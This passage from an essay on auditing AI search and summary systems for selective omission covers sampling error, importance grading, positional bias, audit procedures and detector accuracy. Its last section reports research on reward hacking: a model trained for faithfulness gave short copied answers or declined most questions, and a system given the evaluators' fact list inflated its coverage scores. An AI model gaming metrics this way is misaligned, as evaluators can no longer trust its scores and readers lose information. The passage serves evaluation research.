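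But facts about the same question aren't independent. A summary that skips one trial's safety section may lose four adverse facts at once. The usual remedy is to calculate a gap for each question and treat the questions as the sample. If the facts were independent, the standard deviation of the 20 gaps would be about 28 points. If it is actually 45 points, the interval widens to about −1 to 41, and the auditor can no longer rule out a gap of zero.

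*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, handles this by resampling. It repeatedly draws whole groups of related results at random, with replacement, recalculates the score each time and uses the spread of the scores as the margin of error. Repeated runs of one question belong in one group, because an auditor can learn little about how the system handles asthma from ten summaries of the falls trials. Ignoring such groups appears to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. In the example, correcting a standard error that was 40% too small would be enough to extend the interval down to zero.

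Rickman's counts of health words have this weakness. The test behind them treats each word as a separate observation, although every record produced six summaries per model for each gender. The evidence for Gemma's bias is therefore somewhat weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. (The comparisons of individual words and of tone do take account of the record.)

Extra questions help more than extra runs. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 45 points across questions, an auditor needs about 78 questions to get the margin of error down to 10 points. To compare two systems or two sets of instructions, an auditor should test both on the same questions, because a question's difficulty then affects both results and partly cancels out. Miller (2024) makes the general case for this pairing in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

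Giannouris and colleagues compare paired results with a test that doesn't assume a bell curve. If the goal had no effect, each scenario's difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. A program flips the signs at random 200,000 times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. They ran 60 such tests and adjusted the results for running that many. Without that adjustment, an auditor who tests 12 unbiased systems at the usual 5% level has a 46% chance of wrongly finding at least one of them biased.

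### Importance, length and position

A gap that survives these tests can still have an innocent explanation. Suppose the auditor grades the 240 facts in the example as vital or minor and finds this:

| Grade | Favourable facts kept | Adverse facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Vital | 72 of 80 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Minor | 12 of 40 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 84 of 120 (70%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |

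The 20-point gap disappears when an auditor compares facts of equal importance. The system kept vital facts at the same rate whether they were favourable or unfavourable, and the same was true of minor facts. The gap arose only because a larger share of the favourable facts were vital.

The adjustment will hide a real bias if the grader marks adverse findings as minor because they are adverse. An auditor can check for this by having a second grader grade versions of the studies with the results reversed. A trial's finding on falls should get the same grade whichever way it came out, if the trial's size and quality are unchanged. This check wouldn't work for harms, since a kidney injury matters more than the absence of one.

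Fact length and summary length can both distort the gap. If adverse facts take more words to state, a system may drop them just to save space. Giannouris and colleagues checked for this and found that favourable facts averaged 9.5 words and adverse ones 10.0, though numbers appeared in 17% of the favourable facts and 27% of the adverse ones. Summary length limits how large the gap can be. With six facts on each side, a summary that states 11 of them can't have a gap larger than 0.17, while one that states six can have a gap of 1. A long summary from one system will therefore usually look more balanced than a short one from another.

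Position is probably the most troublesome of the three. Alessa and colleagues found that some summaries favoured the start of a text, and with long inputs the middle is often summarised worst. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) found that on most of their datasets, sentences about the first and last documents were better supported than sentences about those in between. This result concerns accuracy, not omission. To separate the two, the researchers had to match each sentence to the document that supported it best, because if five documents each supply one sentence of a perfectly accurate summary, each document alone supports only 20% of it. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old.

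Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, measured omission more directly and tested five models, including newer ones. They had the models summarise 50 European Parliament debates, used another model to extract what each summary attributed to each speaker, and compared that with the original speech. Most of the models represented speakers in the middle of a debate worst, and the two smallest ignored many of them completely. GPT-5 showed the weakest effect. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not significantly change the position effect.

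To look for political bias, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted how well a summary represented each speech from the speaker's party and position in the debate, with a squared term for position so that the prediction could dip in the middle. With position held constant, the Claude models' summaries still included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said. Position can also hide a bias, as well as create the appearance of one. For Microsoft's small Phi-4 model, a similar lean became measurable only after the researchers reduced the effect of position by having the model summarise each speech separately before combining the summaries.

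In the falls example, a search engine might list studies A to F first. A model that relied on the top results would write something like Summary 1 even if it had no preference for good news. The auditor can test this by shuffling the studies for each run, keeping the same order within each pair as JANUS does. The auditor should also vary the order for any LLM judge, because Wan and colleagues found that reordering the documents changed the accuracy of a GPT-4o judge by up to 7.8 percentage points.

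If the gap disappears after shuffling, the order of the sources caused it. Ordinary users will still get one-sided summaries, though, because the search engine won't shuffle its results for them. Auditors should therefore report both the gap with the original order, which shows what readers receive, and the gap after shuffling, which shows how much of it comes from the model's own bias toward one side.

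## What would a complete audit look like?

Each method described so far catches some omissions and misses others, so a complete audit needs several of them. The order of the steps also matters, because an auditor who has already read the summary will find it hard to make a neutral list of what belongs in it.

### Before anyone reads a summary

The auditor first writes down the question, the reader and the claim that the audit will test. The question and the reader determine whether the inventory should include harms such as the kidney injury in study C, and the claim determines which facts count as favourable. If the claim is that the drug is worth taking, and a summary is unfavourable to the drug, the auditor keeps the same labels and looks for a negative selection gap.

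The next step is to build the evidence inventory through an independent search that follows a written protocol. Two people then grade it. The first rates each study's importance from a description that omits the result, such as "a trial of 900 people that counted falls over a year", so that an unwelcome result can't lower the rating. The second labels each finding as favourable or adverse. Harms can't be rated this way, because nobody can judge how much an injury matters without knowing what it was, so a written rubric is probably the best safeguard for them. The auditor then stores a dated copy of the inventory and its grades where the system's developer can't see it.

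Most of the human work happens at this stage. Pradeep and colleagues' assessors needed about an hour to edit each list of facts, so editing the lists for an 80-question audit would take about two working weeks, not counting the searches.

### Collecting summaries and matching facts

*Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health, points out that the same query can return different sources each time, so one answer is only a sample. An auditor could copy the design that Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) used in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. They took 117 shopping questions that people had typed into chatbots and sent each one three times, usually about two hours apart. For ChatGPT and Gemini, every request used a fresh browser profile with no chat history. Depending on the AI product, the three answers disagreed about whether to call anything "the best"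 for 27% to 40% of the questions.

They also sent each question through the API, the interface that software developers use, a fraction of a second after capturing the answer on the chatbot's website. An API is much easier to automate, but on average the two routes shared only 12.0% of the websites they displayed for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Some of this difference is ordinary variation between runs, so an auditor should compare two runs on the chatbot's website before attributing the difference to the API. Either way, an audit of what the public reads has to collect answers from the public product.

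The next step is to match the facts against the summary by asking one closed question about each fact. Software can do most of this cheaply. The step-by-step checker in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cost $0.14 per note when several notes shared one list of facts, and repeated summaries of one question would also share a list.

A person should still check a sample of the matches for each side separately. Suppose a system states 70% of the favourable facts and 70% of the adverse ones, but the matcher recognises 95% of the favourable statements and only 80% of the adverse ones, because the summaries word the adverse ones more softly. The auditor would measure 66.5% for favourable facts and 56% for adverse ones, and report a gap of 10.5 points that doesn't exist.

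Once the matches are corrected, the auditor calculates the selection gap for each question and tests whether the average gap differs from zero. If it does, paired tests can help find the cause.

### Review and reply

People then review the flagged cases. They need the allegedly missing fact, the source passage and the summary, but not the name of the system. The auditor should mix in some facts that the summary does state, presented as missing, to see how readily reviewers agree that they were omitted. The auditor should also add a random sample of unflagged summaries to estimate how many omissions the software missed.

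*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers a procedure for the reporting step, though it was designed for audits of research that AI systems help produce. The auditors send a draft to the people whose work they examined, who have a set period to request corrections. The auditors respond and then publish. A review board hears appeals and can assign a new team to repeat the audit. A reply period would be especially useful for AI summaries, because the developer may have logs showing that the search never returned an omitted study.

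The published report should give coverage and the selection gap together, with margins of error and separate figures for vital and minor facts. It should also state the date, the product and its settings, and list every vital fact the reviewers confirmed as missing, so that developers know what to investigate.

### When the auditor has only the answer and its links

An auditor without the retrieved documents can still measure coverage and the selection gap against an independent inventory, but finding the cause of an omission is harder. If the null results in studies G to J are missing from the summary, one rough test is to paste all ten studies into the chat and ask again. If the null results now appear, the search probably caused the omission, though a model may well miss less in pasted text than in search results. Without evidence of the cause, the report should attribute the bias to the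 product as a whole, not to the model.

An auditor should open by hand any cited page that software can't read, because a paywalled journal may hold the finding that the summary dropped. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions, software couldn't read 11.7% of the cited pages. The researchers excluded those pages, so sites that block automated access are under-represented in the study.

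Some APIs provide more information than the public product does. OpenAI documents a "sources" field that lists every web address the model consulted, which is often more than the answer cites. The response can also record each search and each page that a reasoning model opened, which would show whether it opened study G. An auditor can block up to 100 websites and rerun the question as a crude removal test. OpenAI's older Chat Completions API doesn't provide the full list of sources, and Gemini's API lists only those used in the answer, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues.

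These logs describe the API's answers, but the public website mostly displays different sources. An outside auditor can therefore get the logs or the answers that people read, but rarely both. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) makes a similar point. Neither the logs nor the website's answers show how the product selects a model, retrieves pages, personalises the answer and edits the result, so an outsider can't tell which of these steps caused a change.

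Logs can also be incomplete. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, analysed about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. For OpenAI's GPT-4o models, the median answer cited every logged page, but 7% of the citations went to pages that weren't in the log. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trimmed the logs, though the models may also have cited some pages from memory. OpenAI now describes its list as complete, and an auditor can test that by looking for cited pages that aren't on it.

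A log may also cover too little of the process. Before writing the final summary, the system in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* drops sources that score poorly for agreement with the others. It scores each source on claims drawn from the rest, so a kidney injury that only study C reports would not raise that study's score. If the log listed only the documents that passed this filter, an auditor would wrongly conclude that the search had missed the dropped ones.

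Access may improve in Europe. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, which brings duties to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. Those duties concern systemic risks, including risks to consumers, and it is not yet clear whether researchers can use them to obtain retrieval logs.

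### Which omissions each method catches

The table assumes the auditor has both the retrieved documents and an independent inventory. "Catches" means the method can detect the omission if its software makes no mistakes.

| Omission | Faithfulness and citation checks | Coverage of the inventory | Balance of cited sources | Open question to an LLM judge | Paired tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unretrieved source: the search never found study G | Misses: they check only statements in the summary | Catches, if the auditor's search found G | Partly: an even target reveals a missing side, but not which study | Misses: G isn't among the documents the judge reads | Misses: the auditor supplies the documents, so the search plays no part |
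| Uncited source: the model received study G and left it out | Partly: a no-contradiction rule can reject a general claim that G contradicts | Catches: G's result is on the list | Partly: the selection looks lopsided only if enough omissions favour one side | Partly: the judge has G but often overlooks gaps | Catches, over many runs: reversing G's result shows whether the result affects its inclusion |
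| Dropped finding: the summary cites study C without the kidney injury | Misses: the rest of the sentence is true | Catches, if the injury is on the list | Misses: study C keeps its single label | Partly: the judge has the finding but often overlooks gaps | Partly: altering the injury in C should change the summary, but wording can blur the result |
| Dropped qualifier: "women over 80" becomes "older people" | Partly: a strict check rejects the broader claim, but a loose one may not | Partly: the list must include the limit | Misses: the source and its side stay the same | Partly: judges find wrong statements more easily than gaps | Partly: the two versions must differ in the limit |
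| Played-down fact: the injury gets half a clause at the end | Misses: the statement is accurate | Misses: the fact counts as stated | Partly: scores that count sentences register the lack of space | Misses: nothing is absent | Partly: the auditor can compare space, order and wording, as JANUS does |

An inventory is the only method here that catches the first three kinds of omission, and it depends on the auditor's own search. The audit also needs a strict faithfulness check, especially for qualifiers. No method in the table reliably catches facts that a summary plays down, so reviewers have to read whole summaries and describe what they took away from them.

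### What a flag means

Real detectors miss many omissions that they could catch in principle. The best published test of omission detectors used clinical notes, and its two working methods had detection rates of 36.9% and 24.6%. Suppose an auditor runs both on 1,000 summaries, 200 of which have a serious omission.

| | Single prompt | Separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an omission that it flags | 74 of 200 (36.9%) | 49 of 200 (24.6%) |
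| Sound summaries that it flags | 50 of 800 (6.2%) | 22 of 800 (2.7%) |
| Flags that are right | 60% | 69% |
| Omissions that it misses | 63% | 75% |
| Unflagged summaries that have an omission | 14% | 16% |

A flag from either method is worth a reviewer's time, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence, lowering the chance of a serious omission only from 20% to 14% or 16%, depending on the method. A developer who advertised that a summary had "passed an omission check" would be greatly overstating what the check shows.

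The share of correct flags also depends on how common omissions are. If only 5% of the summaries had an omission, 24% of the flags from the single prompt would be correct, compared with 32% from the separate steps.

Making a detector more sensitive has limited benefit because it also increases false alarms. When the researchers let the separate steps flag a note for missing a moderately important fact, detection rose to 59.0%, but the method also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes. In the example, reviewers would have to check about 404 flagged summaries to find 118 omissions, and 14% of the unflagged summaries would still have an omission.

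A weak detector can still estimate how common omissions are across a product, even when it can't settle a single case. If *f* is the share of summaries flagged, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, then

share with an omission = (*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

The single prompt flags 12.3% of the summaries in the example, so the formula gives (0.123 − 0.062) / (0.369 − 0.062), or about 20%, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to errors in the rates. If the false-alarm rate were actually 10% rather than 6.2%, the same 12.3% would imply that only about 9% of summaries had an omission.

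For that reason, auditors should not apply the clinical rates to other subjects. The rates come from notes with one planted gap, and they changed sharply when the researchers tested real notes. Summaries of conflicting trials, for example, could be easier or harder to check. An auditor has to measure both rates on a hand-checked sample of the summaries being audited.

### Scoring well without informing the reader

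Once developers train a system to raise a score, the score becomes weaker evidence about the system. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a reward for faithfulness to the retrieved passages. On one set of test questions, its faithfulness rose from 87.1% to 98.9% because it had learned to give short, copied answers, which are almost always judged "supported". Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of words copied from the passages rose from 39% to 73%. Its score for including the known correct answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

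When penalised for copying, the model instead declined 64.5% of the questions, and 67.4% of its sentences followed from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Pham and colleagues had more success when they rewarded each sentence separately, and only if it was in the model's own words, added something to the question and was supported by the passages. Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate of sentences in the model's own words fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. This method still wouldn't discourage selective omission, because it rewards a fifth favourable finding as much as the first adverse one.

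Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) that rewarding accuracy alone produced short answers, while rewarding both accuracy and detail could produce padding. When they asked an early model who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law. They reduced the problem by also rewarding answers that a language model preferred to the original model's answer. A model summarizing the falls trials could similarly pad its summary with true facts about hip fractures.

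A system can also inflate its coverage score if it has access to the inventory. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a report-writing system and gave it the evaluators' list of facts and the LLM judge's prompts. It scored 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures, including coverage of the list. When the researchers compared one of these reports with the ordinary version, they couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts. Even without a leak, a system that uses a language model to predict the important facts may guess much of a list that a similar model wrote. This is a good reason to have people write or heavily edit the inventory.

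These experiments tuned systems to score well on faithfulness and coverage, but balance scores look at least as easy to satisfy. An answer passes DeepTRACE's test for one-sidedness with a single opposing sentence, so a developer could add "Some studies found no benefit" to every summary and never fail. The selection gap is harder to game, but a summary could still close it by listing several mild side effects while omitting the kidney injury. The auditor should therefore compare facts of equal importance.

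Long lists of links can create a similar impression of thoroughness. In the DeepTRACE audit, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that YouChat's deep research mode listed 57 sources per answer on average and left 66% of them uncited. A developer who trains on users' preferences may have an incentive to make answers look well sourced, though these figures don't show that anyone tuned YouChat to do so. In *Search Arena* (2025), which analysed people's preferences between AI search answers, irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29).

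More careful readers may instead penalise extra citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 cases in which researchers, who could open the sources, chose between answers to scientific questions. A typical increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a typical increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. The incentive to pad answers with citations therefore seems to depend on whose preferences the developer collects.

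Dietz and colleagues recommend testing systems on platforms that keep the evaluation material hidden from developers. That conflicts with the need to publish an inventory so that others can check the audit. An auditor can do both by keeping the inventory secret until it is published with the report, then writing new questions for the next round.
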